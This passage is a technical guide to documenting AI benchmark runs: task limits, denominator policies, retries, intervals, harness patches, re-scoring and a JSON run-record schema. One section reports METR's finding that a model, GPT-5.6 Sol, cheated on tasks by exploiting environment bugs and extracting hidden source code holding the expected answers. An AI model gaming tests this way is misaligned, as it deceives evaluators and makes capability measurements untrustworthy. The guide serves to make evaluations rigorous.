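An evaluator who chooses tasks after seeing the results can raise a score without changing any answers. If a model solves 18 of 40 tasks and the evaluator drops ten unsolved ones as unsuitable, the score rises from 45% to 60%. Some late exclusions are legitimate, since evaluators often discover a broken task only when they investigate why the model failed it. One row in SECURE's public files has no question, and the audit's harness drops it before the run. An evaluator who finds a fault after the run should check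 the solved tasks for the same fault, remove any that have it, and publish the score with and without the exclusions.

### Limit flags and status fields

Most harnesses have a setting that restricts a run to a few tasks. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program, this setting is called `limit`, and the *entry points* page advises users to "only use this for testing". A value below 1 sets the fraction of examples to run, and a value of 1 or more sets the number, so 0.5 runs half of the examples and 1 runs a single example. A separate setting, `samples`, selects particular examples.

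The limit applies to each task set separately, which can change the mix of questions. CTI-Bench has five sets of 2,500, 1,000, 1,000, 60 and 50 questions, and a limit of 100 would leave 100, 100, 100, 60 and 50. The largest set, of general knowledge questions, would shrink from 54% of the benchmark to 24%, so an average over all questions would no longer measure the same thing.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source harness, records a run's limit and outcome in separate fields. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, a reference page for the log format, a run's status is "started", "success", "cancelled" or "error", none of which means "partial". A run limited to ten tasks can therefore end as a "success" once the harness has processed all ten, and only the `limit` or `sample_id` field shows that the benchmark contains more tasks.

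UK AISI's *Log Files* tells users to check that the status is "success" before they analyse any results. This is a good way to catch a crashed run, but it doesn't distinguish a completed benchmark from a smoke test. It doesn't guarantee that every selected task finished, either. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes two ways in which a run with failed or unfinished tasks can end as a success:

- The evaluator tells Inspect to score tasks that ended in an error and never to fail a run because of errors.
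- The program crashes, and the operator recovers the log with an option that closes the tasks still in progress as errors. If every expected task then has a final entry, Inspect changes the status to "success".

Both options are useful. The second spares the evaluator from endlessly restarting the few agents that may hang every time. Inspect also lets the operator limit how many tasks can be closed this way, so that nobody mistakes a provider's outage for a few stuck agents. But the record still needs to include the counts as well as the status.

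The documentation for eval-hub, a server that schedules benchmark runs, includes an example of how results can omit the limit on the number of questions. The example job has a limit of 100 questions from a science set that, according to another page, contains 2,376. The finished job has the status "completed", an accuracy of 0.85 and a "pass" against its threshold, but the results don't include a question count. The limit appears only in the job's settings, which the sample list of finished jobs omits. A dashboard built from that list would show 85% with no sign that the run had left out 96% of the questions.

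Inspect's logs contain task counts, but `total_samples` is easy to misread. Inspect calls each task a sample, yet `total_samples` is the number of tasks multiplied by the number of times the model attempts each, so ten tasks with five attempts each give a total of 50. If the operator ends a run early in an orderly way, `total_samples` still holds the planned number, while `logged_samples` holds the number Inspect processed.

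### Denominator policy

A benchmark score can depend heavily on which responses are included in the denominator. In CTI-Bench's root-cause mapping task, a model names the weakness behind each of 1,000 vulnerabilities. The extractor found a readable answer in only two of Gemma-4's responses, and both were correct. CTI-Bench leaves unreadable responses out of the total, so Gemma-4 scored 2 out of 2, or 100.0%. When Berriche and colleagues divided by all the questions, it scored 2 out of 1,000, or 0.2%.

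Neither figure is a good estimate of Gemma-4's skill. The model scored 70.9% on new responses generated with standardised settings. The most informative number in the original run was the count of 998 unreadable answers, because an evaluator who noticed it would have checked the prompt and the extractor.

The two policies can also distort comparisons between benchmarks. Gemma-4 originally scored 9.5% on SecEval, counting all questions. Next to its 100.0% on the other benchmark, this made the model look perfect at one kind of security question and very poor at another. In the standardised runs it scored 78.3% on SecEval, slightly better than on the other benchmark.

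The gap between the policies equals the score on the readable answers multiplied by the unreadable share of all answers. For Gemma-4, that is 100% × 0.998, or 99.8 points. If only 1% of the answers are unreadable, the choice of policy changes the score by at most one point.

Dropping unreadable answers favors models that skip questions they are likely to get wrong. A model that answered only the ten easiest questions in 1,000 could score 100%. Counting every unreadable answer as wrong is the better default, even though it lowers a model's score when the extractor misses a correct answer, because evaluators can repair the extractor and rerun it on the stored responses. If few unreadable answers remain after that, the two policies give nearly the same score.

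Scores that are not simple percentages need an extra rule for missing answers. In AthenaBench's task on severity scores, the released code leaves out any answer without a readable vector, which affected nine of the 10 models in the audit. When the team re-scored the same responses and gave each unreadable one the largest possible error, the scores of those nine models fell by up to 85.4 points, with a median drop of 55.9. Even a careless guess would usually have a smaller error, so the new scores are best read as lower bounds.

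### Model failures and equipment failures

Wrong, empty and incorrectly formatted answers all come from the model, and under the policy above they count against it. A judge going offline provides no information about the model, so the audit's harness removes a task from both the numerator and the denominator if the request to the judge fails.

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* applies a similar rule and illustrates it with four tasks. The model gets the first right and the second wrong. On the third, the scoring program fails, and on the fourth, the judge gives a verdict that the program can't read. If the evaluator has allowed the run to continue after errors, Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%, based on the first two tasks. The accuracy on all four could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

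The accuracy can depend on whether the evaluator has set Inspect to score tasks that fail while the model is still working on them. Suppose the third task had failed this way. With the setting on, Inspect would score whatever the model had done so far, and if it marked that work incorrect, the accuracy would fall to one in three.

Inspect can store a reason with each score, and the standard reasons show whose output failed. Unreadable formats, refusals and empty responses refer to the model's output, "grader_failed" to the judge's and "scoring_failed" to the scoring program's. An evaluator can use these reasons to fill in several of the record's counts. But the reason is optional, and Inspect doesn't count a task as unscored if the scoring program returns nothing, so the evaluator should still check that the scored, unscored and failed tasks add up to the number selected.

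Khare warns in *A benchmark result without lineage is just a screenshot* against storing missing values as zeros, because each zero is a claim. In a security record, a zero for a task that never started would wrongly indicate that the model tried it and failed.

Some cases involving agents are harder to classify. If an agent reaches its message limit, Inspect scores its work so far, and UK AISI's *setting limits* says this will usually count as incorrect. That is reasonable, because the limit is part of the test. But if an agent's exploit crashes the container it is working in, the crash could count as a model failure, because a competent attacker would have avoided it, or as an equipment failure, because a sturdier container would have survived. Evaluators can defend either choice as long as they make it before the run, because afterwards they will know which one gives the better score.

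Whether refused tasks count toward the score also depends on a setting. By default, Inspect scores a task even if the model or its filter refuses it. With the `fail_on_refusal` option, Inspect records the task as an error and excludes it from the denominator, so the same refusals can lower the score in one run and have no effect in another.

### A run that stopped early

Suppose an evaluator selects all 40 tasks in a capture-the-flag benchmark. The agent finishes 30 tasks and solves 18 of them. Another 6 fail for infrastructure reasons, and the run stops before the last 4 begin. The counts add up because the 30 finished and 6 failed tasks make 36 started, and the 4 that never started bring the total to 40. Under the second rule, this is an interrupted run.

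| Calculation | Score | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 18 / 30 | 60% | Share of the finished tasks that the agent solved |
| 18 / 36 | 50% | Share of the started tasks, with infrastructure failures counted as wrong |
| 18 / 40 | 45% | Score if the agent would have solved none of the ten missing tasks |
| 28 / 40 | 70% | Score if the agent would have solved all ten |

The last two rows are bounds on the score this run would have had if every task had finished. With c solved tasks, m missing tasks and n selected tasks, the lower bound is c/n and the upper bound is (c + m)/n. The bounds are wide because a quarter of the tasks are missing. They show that the agent would have solved more than 40% of the benchmark, but not whether it would have solved more than half.

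The 60% is a fair estimate only if the missing tasks resemble the finished ones, and often they don't. Long tasks that use a lot of memory are more likely to crash, and if the file runs from easy to hard, the four that never started are the hardest. If the ten missing tasks were a random draw, a 95% interval for the full score would run from about 51% to 69%. That is not much narrower than the bounds, which hold without that assumption, so there is little reason to make it.

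### Retries and repeated attempts

The best remedy for an interrupted run is to finish it. Inspect's `eval-retry` command reuses the results of finished tasks, reruns the others and writes a new log under the same task identifier. The record should link both logs and give their dates, since a model alias may have been pointed at a different model in between. The tasks also need fixed identifiers. Without them, the command may match old results to the wrong tasks if the evaluator has shuffled the tasks in a way that Inspect does not detect.

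Harnesses can also retry single tasks during a run. UK AISI warns that this can distort the results if some kinds of task fail more often than others, because those tasks get extra chances. A constructed case shows how large the effect can be:

1. A model has a 50% chance of solving any task.
2. Half of its unsuccessful attempts, or 25% of all attempts, end in a crash that the harness mistakes for an infrastructure failure.
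3. The harness retries each crashed task once, and the model solves half of those.
4. The score rises to 50% + 12.5%, or 62.5%, even if tasks that crash twice count as wrong.

Retries would cause no such bias if crashes were unrelated to the model's mistakes. Inspect keeps the errors that led to each retry, and UK AISI advises evaluators to compare the retried tasks with the rest. A failed request to a judge can also make Inspect rerun the whole task, so the model writes a new answer even though nothing was wrong with the old one.

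Repeated attempts differ from retries because the evaluator plans them for every task. According to UK AISI's *inspect log*, Inspect can combine their scores by taking the mean, median, most common result or maximum, or by requiring a minimum number of successes. Taking the maximum gives best-of-n scoring, which counts a task as solved if any of its n attempts succeeds.

Missing attempts are easy to overlook once the harness has combined each task's attempts into one score. If a model gets a task right on one of two attempts and the judge fails on the other, Inspect's default method gives the task full marks and counts it as scored. Under best-of-n, missing attempts lower the score. With a 20% chance of success per attempt, the score falls from 67% to 49% if only three of five attempts finish. The record should therefore give the number of planned and finished attempts for each task.

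An evaluator can also run the whole benchmark several times and publish the best run. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, it will score 50% on average, but the best of five runs will average about 59%. The record therefore has to list all five runs.

### Intervals for small runs

Suppose a model solves eight tasks in a ten-task smoke test. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives 55% to 105%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small runs:

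(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 10 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from about 49% to 94%. An older "exact" method gives a wider interval, 44% to 97%, so the record should name the method used. Perfect scores also need a Wilson or exact interval, because the usual formula gives them an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval is 72% to 100% for ten successes in ten, and 34% to 100% for Gemma-4's two in two.

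These intervals assume that the tasks were chosen at random, which is rare in smoke tests. If a benchmark of 40 tasks contains ten easy ones and the smoke test uses exactly those, a model that solves eight of them may solve nothing else. Its score on the whole benchmark would then be 20%, far below the interval calculated from the smoke test.

Without a count, a reader cannot calculate a confidence interval. The same example job in eval-hub's documentation includes a security scan with an attack success rate of 0.12, again without the number of attacks. That rate could come from 3 successes in 25 attacks, which would give an interval from 4% to 30%, or from 300 in 2,500, which would give 11% to 13%.

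### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The right interval also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. In AI 800-3, NIST shows that benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (on the wider set of similar questions) need different calculations. The usual formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

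The reason is that the two measures have different sources of error. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving task i, with n tasks and K attempts at each. The variance of the average score is then:

benchmark accuracy: (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)/K

generalized accuracy: the same amount + (variance of pᵢ between tasks)/n

The first quantity measures the model's inconsistency on individual tasks, and more attempts at each task reduce it. The second also includes chance variation in which tasks were chosen for the benchmark, and only adding tasks reduces that part.

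Suppose two agents each score 45% on 40 tasks. The first always solves the same 18 and fails the other 22. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 45%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about 15 points either way, and more attempts at the same tasks won't reduce that uncertainty. The second has a 45% chance of solving each task. After one attempt per task, its benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are both uncertain by about 15 points, and five attempts per task reduce this to about 7.

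Real tasks fall between these extremes. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each logical fallacy question, but their results varied more between table questions. Extra attempts at the same questions would therefore improve the precision of the logical fallacy score more than that of the table score.

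NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that can estimate each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. It usually gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions. NIST tested it on 22 language models and three general benchmarks, none of them about security. Capture-the-flag tasks may fit a "wider set of similar questions" less well, because their creators invent new kinds of puzzle and rarely draw tasks at random from any defined set.

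A security record should specify which accuracy its interval describes and list the number of tasks separately from the number of attempts. Forty tasks with five attempts each produce 200 results, and putting 200 into the usual formula would give an uncertainty of 7 points for both agents. The correct uncertainty for the first agent's generalized accuracy is still 15 points.

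## Recording changes to the harness and to the results

Almost every evaluator has to change a benchmark before it will run. The creators may have left a setting unspecified, or their code may fail on a model released later. A patch is a change to the published harness, prompts, tasks or scorer. Post-processing is a change to outputs or scores after the model has answered. Both belong in the run record, since either can change a score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

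Berriche and colleagues audited 72 settings and found that 44 (61%) can't be reproduced from the documentation alone, because it either leaves them out or doesn't match the released material. MMLU-CS has one gap among its nine settings, while RedSage-Bench and SecBench have eight each. SecBench's creators released questions but no prompt, code to query a model or scoring program. Anyone who runs SecBench has to write all three, so no SecBench score can be called "unmodified".

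Released code doesn't always establish which settings are official. CyberMetric's README and evaluation script contain different prompts, and RedSage-Bench's two example configurations format the conversation in incompatible ways. If an evaluator reports using "the official settings" for either benchmark, readers can't tell which version was used.

### Four labels for a change

Berriche and colleagues kept a ledger of their decisions and gave each one of four labels.

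| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | Keep the released behaviour | AthenaBench's formula for severity scores, with the divisor of 7.7 now stated openly |
| Fix | Change something that prevents a valid run | CyberMetric's prompt, whose placeholder "ANSWER: X" misled four models |
| Normalize | Replace a working rule with one that suits every benchmark | MMLU-CS's ranking of letters by log-probability, replaced by generated answers |
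| Supply | Choose a value that the creators left open | SecBench's prompt, which the team wrote around the released questions and options |

The ledger covers 42 of the 72 settings. Of these, the team supplied 24, normalized 13, fixed four and retained one. The retained count is low partly because the ledger leaves out many retained settings that needed no decision. An evaluator who recorded only bug fixes would have recorded four of the team's 41 changes.

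Choosing a label takes some judgement. The team counts its switch to the sampling settings in the CyberMetric paper as a fix, but the released script runs without those settings, and another evaluator might call the switch a normalization. The record should give a reason for each label so that readers can disagree with the choice.

The effect of a fix can be hard to measure, as with the CyberMetric placeholder. Besides Foundation-Sec and Gemma-4, the placeholder affected Primus-Nemotron, which returned nothing for 401 of the 500 questions, and Primus-Merged, which carried on writing the instruction 343 times. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, while the median of the six unaffected models was 91.9%. The audit team reports the 90.9-point difference as the placeholder's effect on Foundation-Sec, but labels it an estimate because they never reran the model with only the placeholder changed.

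The estimate of 90.9 points assumes that Foundation-Sec would otherwise have matched a typical peer. It is probably somewhat too high, because Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% in the standardised run. The actual gain of 84.2 points isn't a reliable measure either, because the standardised harness also replaced the extractor and made locally run models write at least 50 tokens. That minimum was meant to prevent empty answers and may have eliminated some of Foundation-Sec's by itself.

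The team did not measure the individual effects of 28 of the 42 decisions in the ledger. This is normal because testing each prompt or inference setting requires another run, but it means readers can rarely tell from a list of changes how much each one mattered.

### A record of each patch

Most evaluators already use Git, a program that tracks versions of code, and it can supply most of the record:

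1. Before changing anything, write down the address of the published harness and the hash of the commit that you start from.
2. Commit your changes to a local copy and record that commit too.
3. Just before the run, check for uncommitted edits and store the answer as yes or no. The command `git status --porcelain` prints nothing if there are none.
4. Save the diff, which lists every line that differs between the two versions. If it contains answers or exploits that must stay private, publish its hash and keep the file.
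5. For each change, note the label, the reason and the models whose runs used it.
6. State whether you made the change before or after you saw any scores, and what prompted it.

The third step catches edits that someone forgot to commit before starting the run. When that happens, the harness can log a valid commit hash for code that didn't produce the score. The diff can also be incomplete, because `git diff` leaves out new files that Git isn't tracking. An evaluator who puts a new extractor in its own file has to add the file to Git or save it separately.

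The starting commit has to cover the grader as well as the prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi use the term "grader opacity" for papers that describe a grader without specifying its version. A small change to a grader can change scores, and two versions can disagree on borderline cases. The original SWE-bench paper received only half credit for identifying its benchmark, partly because it doesn't specify the version of either the dataset or the grader.

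The sixth step matters because people look for bugs when a score surprises them, and a low score for a strong model is more surprising than a high one. Suppose bugs make five models score five points too low and another five score five points too high, so the average across the ten is correct. If the evaluator investigates and fixes only the low scores, the average ends up 2.5 points too high, even though every patch was correct.

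A patch made after seeing scores can still be necessary, like the higher token limit for GPT-5.4 on SecEval. To avoid searching only for errors that lowered one model's score, an evaluator can apply the patch to every model and check a random sample of answers that the scorer marked correct.

### Re-scoring and re-generation

Re-scoring applies a new rule to stored outputs, so it can test a new extractor, scoring rule, denominator policy or way of averaging. A new prompt, chat format, temperature, token limit or stop sequence requires re-generation, which means querying the model again.

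Let R be the stored responses, E the old extraction and scoring rule, E′ the new one, and A the rule for combining marks. The effect of the new rule is:

A(E′(R)) − A(E(R))

The responses are the same in both terms, so the rule accounts for the whole difference. If the evaluator changes the prompt instead, the model writes new responses R′, and the difference becomes:

A(E(R′)) − A(E(R))

R′ can differ from R because of the new prompt, random variation, or a change at the provider. Berriche and colleagues did not measure how much their scores vary over repeated generations. A shift of 80 points is far too large to be random variation, but a shift of one or two might be. The best control is to run the old prompt again alongside the new one and compare the two fresh sets of responses.

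Re-scoring can't recover an answer that the model never gave, and none of the responses that CyberMetric's extractor rejected contained an answer. If the new rule uses a language model as the judge, its verdicts may vary, so the evaluator has to store them. Switching from generated answers to log-probabilities requires a separate run.

The team used its stored responses to find out whether new responses or new marking had changed the models' rankings more. It measured this with Spearman's rank correlation:

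ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the number of places a model moved and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The team marked the old and the new responses with the same simple extractor, and on AthenaBench the two rankings had a correlation of 0.34. When it marked the new responses with both the simple extractor and the judge, the correlation was 0.99. Nearly all the reordering on AthenaBench therefore came from the new responses. On SECURE the correlations were 0.80 and 0.58, so the change of marking mattered more. New responses caused more reordering than the change of marking on five of the eight benchmarks. This separation of the two effects is least reliable for CTI-Bench, because the simple extractor reproduced its original ranking poorly (a correlation of 0.53).

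### Edited scores, merged reruns and discarded runs

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness, can record most changes to results. The evaluator still has to add some details.

| Change | What Inspect can record | What the evaluator should add |
|---|---|---|
| Score edited by hand | Old and new values, author, time and an optional reason | Number of edits, and the total before and after |
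| Stored outputs re-scored | Old and new scores side by side | Which of the two is the published score |
| Tasks invalidated | Author, time and an optional reason | The marks those tasks had before |
| Settings changed during the run | Old and new values, author, time and an optional reason | Which tasks ran before the change |
| Interrupted run continued | A new log with the same task identifier | Whether the code changed in between |

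According to UK AISI, Inspect keeps the original value and every later edit in a score's history and recalculates the totals by default. An edit changes only the copy in memory until the evaluator saves the log, and by default the edited log replaces the old file. The new file contains the history, but a reader who sees only the new total cannot tell that anyone edited a score.

Replacing every score can leave less evidence of the change than editing a single score. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, Inspect normally adds new scores beside the old ones and writes them to a separate file whose name ends in "-scored". If an evaluator chooses to overwrite both the scores and the file, the old results are lost unless someone kept a copy.

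A record of changes made during a run needs a timestamp for each task. Inspect has a function that works out the settings at the end of a run, but UK AISI explains that an operator can change a setting, such as the time limit, during the run. If the operator lifts the limit halfway through, the final settings show no limit, although half of the agents worked under one.

Merged reruns can combine scores from two versions of the code. When an evaluator resumes an interrupted run, Inspect runs the unfinished tasks using the task file named in the log. If the evaluator has fixed a bug in that file since the crash, the earlier scores come from the old code and the later ones from the new. It is cleanest to start again, but if that is too expensive, the record should give the commit used for each task.

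Invalidated tasks create a similar problem, because Inspect automatically reruns them when they belong to a set of evaluations. This is convenient after a fault in the test environment, but an evaluator who invalidates only the tasks the model failed gives it a second chance at them.

A discarded run should stay in the record with its date, its score if it had one, and the reason for discarding it. The most convincing reasons, such as a wrong model name or a missing system prompt, don't depend on the score. A result that looks too low may justify an investigation, but that isn't in itself a reason to discard the run. The public database that Batzner and colleagues built applies this principle to published results. Nobody can alter a record after the database accepts it, and contributors handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions.

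### Corrected answer keys

Changing the answer key is one of the riskier forms of post-processing, because an evaluator usually discovers a suspicious key when models disagree with it. Berriche and colleagues tested how reliably such disagreement indicates a wrong key. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer agreed on an answer that differed from the key. GPT-5.4, with access to authoritative security sources, checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions.

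The key was wrong in 238 cases (23.8%) and right in 653 (65.4%). In 16 cases both the key and the models were wrong, and 91 remained uncertain. People reviewed 50 of these verdicts and confirmed 46. Changing the key to match the majority of models would therefore have introduced an error about two times in three.

Some of the confirmed errors are obvious. The key to one RedSage-Bench question gives the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52. Correcting such a key is reasonable, but a search based on disagreement finds only errors that made most models lose a point. It misses wrong keys that most models match, so the corrections tend to raise scores.

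The team kept the published answer keys for its standardised scores. A new key requires only re-scoring, so an evaluator can easily publish the score under both keys, with a list of the questions on which they differ.

The audit team also had to repair some of its own verdicts before calculating the scores, because the judge's instructions and the answer key used different formats on SECURE's true-or-false task. This mismatch caused two of the seven judge errors that people found in the hardest cases. A record of only the final verdicts would not show these repairs.

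### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A case from general task evaluation shows how much one decision about the results can change a measurement. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

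| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's work is the same in all three. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

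Each treatment assumes something about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval.

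If a run includes attempts flagged as cheating, its record should give the number of flagged attempts, the method used to detect them, and the score under each way of treating them. The detection method matters because undetected cheating still counts as success. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a patch to the prompt could change the number of flagged attempts.

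Breaking into a security benchmark's scoring system may take some of the same skill that its capture-the-flag tasks are supposed to measure. An evaluator can reasonably treat a break-in as a rule violation or as evidence of skill, but should choose before seeing which models do it.

### Patched or unpatched scores

Evaluators disagree about whether to patch a faulty benchmark. Some leave it unpatched so they can compare their score with published ones, since a patch changes the test. Others patch it because an unpatched score may measure only a bug, as Foundation-Sec's score of 1.0% on CyberMetric did.

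The argument for leaving the benchmark alone holds only if the published scores came from the same harness. Batzner and colleagues report that the model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because the evaluations used different harnesses. A third evaluator who changed nothing would still have to find out which score to compare with.

Reporting both a patched and an unpatched score seems the obvious answer. We can test this with the Qatar audit, because the team ranked its 10 models under each benchmark's original procedure and again under the standardised harness. In the table, "gaps" are the settings that a reader could not reproduce from the documentation.

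| Benchmark | Gaps, out of nine | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Models that moved three or more places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 1 | −0.47 | −0.71 to −0.25 | 9 |
| SecEval | 6 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.15 | 7 |
| AthenaBench | 5 | 0.42 | 0.39 to 0.47 | 3 |
| SecBench | 8 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.58 | 4 |
| CTI-Bench | 5 | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 4 |
| SECURE | 6 | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.72 | 4 |
| RedSage-Bench | 8 | 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.72 | 2 |
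| CyberMetric | 5 | 0.73 | 0.47 to 0.81 | 2 |

On MMLU-CS, the squared changes in rank add up to 242, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 242 / 990 = −0.47. Models specialised for security held the top three places under the original procedure, while general models held the top five under the standardised one. A company that chose a model using only one of these rankings would not know that the other favoured a different type of model.

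MMLU-CS also has by far the best documentation of the eight, so a well-documented procedure can still give a fragile ranking. (With only 100 questions, it is the smallest benchmark too, although the interval suggests that the choice of questions doesn't explain the reversal.)

Two scores are also useful when they agree. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each had the same rank with both scores on six of the eight benchmarks, so someone choosing between them would seldom have needed to decide which score was right.

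The audit's "original" rankings already contain patches. It reports that GPT-5.4's rank on SecEval didn't change, which is possible only if the original rank uses the repaired score of 81.4%. With the unrepaired score of 0.3%, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first, and all 10 models, rather than nine, would have moved three or more places on some benchmark. The correlation for SecEval would have been −0.52 instead of 0.03. The original ranking for MMLU-CS also uses generated answers, although the official method uses log-probabilities.

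The standardised harness is a set of choices as well. Berriche and colleagues list four that have defensible alternatives:

- a language model extracts and marks the answers;
- unreadable answers count as wrong;
- related threat groups earn no credit;
- models write their answers instead of having their log-probabilities compared.

Four choices with two options each allow 16 different harnesses, and an evaluator could defend any of them. With the team's version, the average score rose on every benchmark, by between 1.3 and 32.9 points, as expected from repairs. But Sonnet 4.6's score on SecEval fell from 78.0% to 71.8%, even though its original answers had been readable, so the harness did more than remove faults. The team presents it as a diagnostic tool and does not claim it is the only correct evaluator.

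Reporting both the patched and unpatched scores is best when both exist, as long as each has its own list of changes. If the published version can't produce valid answers, the evaluator should record that the run failed and give no unpatched score. For changes that need only re-scoring, the evaluator can also publish the effect of each one separately.

Scores from a patched harness should be compared with other scores from the same harness, so the evaluator should rerun some models that already have published results. The choice of models matters because patches can affect some models much more than others. On CyberMetric, GPT-5.4 scored 96.0% under both the original and patched harnesses, while Foundation-Sec went from 1.0% to 85.2%. An evaluator who reran only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that the patches made no difference.

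## Writing and storing the run record

A run record is most useful as one file that both people and programs can read. JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, suits this purpose. A value can be a number, text, true or false, a list, another set of name-value pairs, or `null`, which means there is no value.

The example record below describes the capture-the-flag run that stopped early, with 30 of 40 tasks finished and 18 solved. Its names, dates and shortened hashes are fictional. The blocks form a valid JSON file when put together inside one pair of braces. The tables mark a field "software" if the harness can fill it in and "person" if someone has to state it.

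### The record, block by block

```json
"record": {
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "id": "3b0d7a52-6c1f-4e8a-9b27-d41f5e60c8a3",
  "supersedes": null
},
"run": {
  "evaluator": "Example Security Lab",
  "relationship": "independent of the developer",
  "purpose": "measurement",
  "kind": "interrupted",
  "started_at": "2026-09-21T08:02:11Z",
  "ended_at": "2026-09-21T19:47:50Z",
  "stop_cause": "power failure on the host machine"
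},
```

| Field | What it holds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | The version of the file layout, so that programs can still read old records | Software |
| `id` | A random identifier for this record | Software |
| `supersedes` | The identifier of an earlier record that this one corrects | Person |
| `evaluator`, `relationship` | Who ran the benchmark, and their connection to the model's developer | Person |
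| `purpose` | Measurement or smoke test, entered before the run | Person |
| `kind` | Smoke test, subset, interrupted or completed, worked out from the purpose and the counts | Software |
| `started_at`, `ended_at` | The start and end of the run in universal time | Software |
| `stop_cause` | Why the run ended early | Person |

```json
"model": {
  "requested": "model-m-latest",
  "served": ["model-m-2026-09-03"],
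  "name_type": "alias",
  "provider": "Example AI",
  "endpoint": null,
  "api_version": "v1",
  "region": "eu-west",
  "weights_commit": null,
  "precision": null,
  "serving_engine": null,
  "access_tier": "standard",
  "filter": "on",
  "fallback_models": []
},
"request": {
  "system_prompt_sha256": "9d41c07e...",
  "chat_format": "provider's own",
  "temperature": null,
  "top_p": null,
  "top_k": null,
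  "seed": null,
  "max_output_tokens": 32000,
  "stop_sequences": [],
  "reasoning_effort": "high",
  "attempts_per_task": 1
},
```

| Field | What it holds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `requested`, `served` | The name in the request, and every model name in the responses | Software |
| `name_type` | Alias or snapshot, according to the provider's documentation | Person |
| `provider`, `endpoint`, `api_version`, `region` | The route to the model | Software |
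| `weights_commit`, `precision`, `serving_engine` | The files and program behind an open model | Software for local runs, otherwise person |
| `access_tier`, `filter` | The account's approval and the state of the safeguards | Person |
| `fallback_models` | Other models that the evaluator allowed to answer | Software |
| `system_prompt_sha256`, `chat_format` | A hash of the standing instructions, and the format of the conversation | Software |
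| Remaining request fields | The values sent, taken from the final request | Software |

```json
"agent": {
  "loop": "example-agent",
  "loop_commit": "51be09f...",
  "tools": ["shell", "python", "submit_flag"],
  "max_steps": 100,
  "max_minutes": 60,
  "network": "task network only",
  "image_digest": "sha256:c27fa1...",
  "memory_gb": {"guaranteed": 8, "maximum": 16},
  "processors": {"guaranteed": 2, "maximum": 4}
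},
"benchmark": {
  "name": "Example CTF",
  "version": "2.1",
  "commit": "e80d13c...",
  "selection_rule": "all tasks",
  "task_list_sha256": "44b6f2d9..."
},
"scoring": {
  "scored_field": "text sent to submit_flag",
  "success_rule": "exact match within three guesses",
  "judge": null,
  "metric": "share of tasks solved",
  "higher_is_better": true,
  "denominator_policy": "marked + unreadable + blocked",
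  "score": 0.60,
  "lower_bound": 0.45,
  "upper_bound": 0.70
},
```

| Field | What it holds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `loop`, `loop_commit`, `tools` | The agent software and what the agent could use | Software |
| `max_steps`, `max_minutes` | The limits on each task | Software |
| `network` | What the agent could reach | Person |
| `image_digest`, `memory_gb`, `processors` | The container and its computing power | Software |
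| `name`, `version`, `commit` | The exact release of the benchmark | Software |
| `selection_rule` | How the evaluator chose the tasks | Person |
| `task_list_sha256` | A hash of the list of selected tasks | Software |
| `scored_field`, `success_rule`, `judge` | What the scorer read, what it accepted, and the judge model if there was one | Person |
| `metric`, `higher_is_better`, `denominator_policy` | How to interpret the score | Person |
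| `score`, `lower_bound`, `upper_bound` | The result, and its limits if all 40 tasks had finished | Software |

```json
"counts": {
  "in_version": 40,
  "released": 40,
  "selected": 40,
  "started": 36,
  "never_started": 4,
  "infrastructure_failures": 6,
  "blocked": 0,
  "finished": 30,
  "unreadable": 0,
  "judge_failures": 0,
  "marked": 30,
  "scored": 30,
  "solved": 18
},
```

A person has to look up `in_version`, because the public files may be incomplete. Software can count the rest.

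```json
"code": {
  "harness": "example-harness 0.9.4",
  "starting_commit": "a7719be...",
  "run_commit": "d02c5e8...",
  "uncommitted_edits": false,
  "changes": [{
    "label": "fix",
    "what": "container start-up limit: 30 to 120 seconds",
    "reason": "large images started too slowly",
    "when": "after the smoke test, before this run"
  }],
  "post_processing": []
},
"related_runs": [{
  "id": "c96e1f08-2a7d-4b35-8e51-07f3ad92b6c4",
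  "kind": "smoke test",
  "note": "three tasks, one day earlier"
}],
"files": [
  {"path": "plan.json", "sha256": "0be87a...", "public": true},
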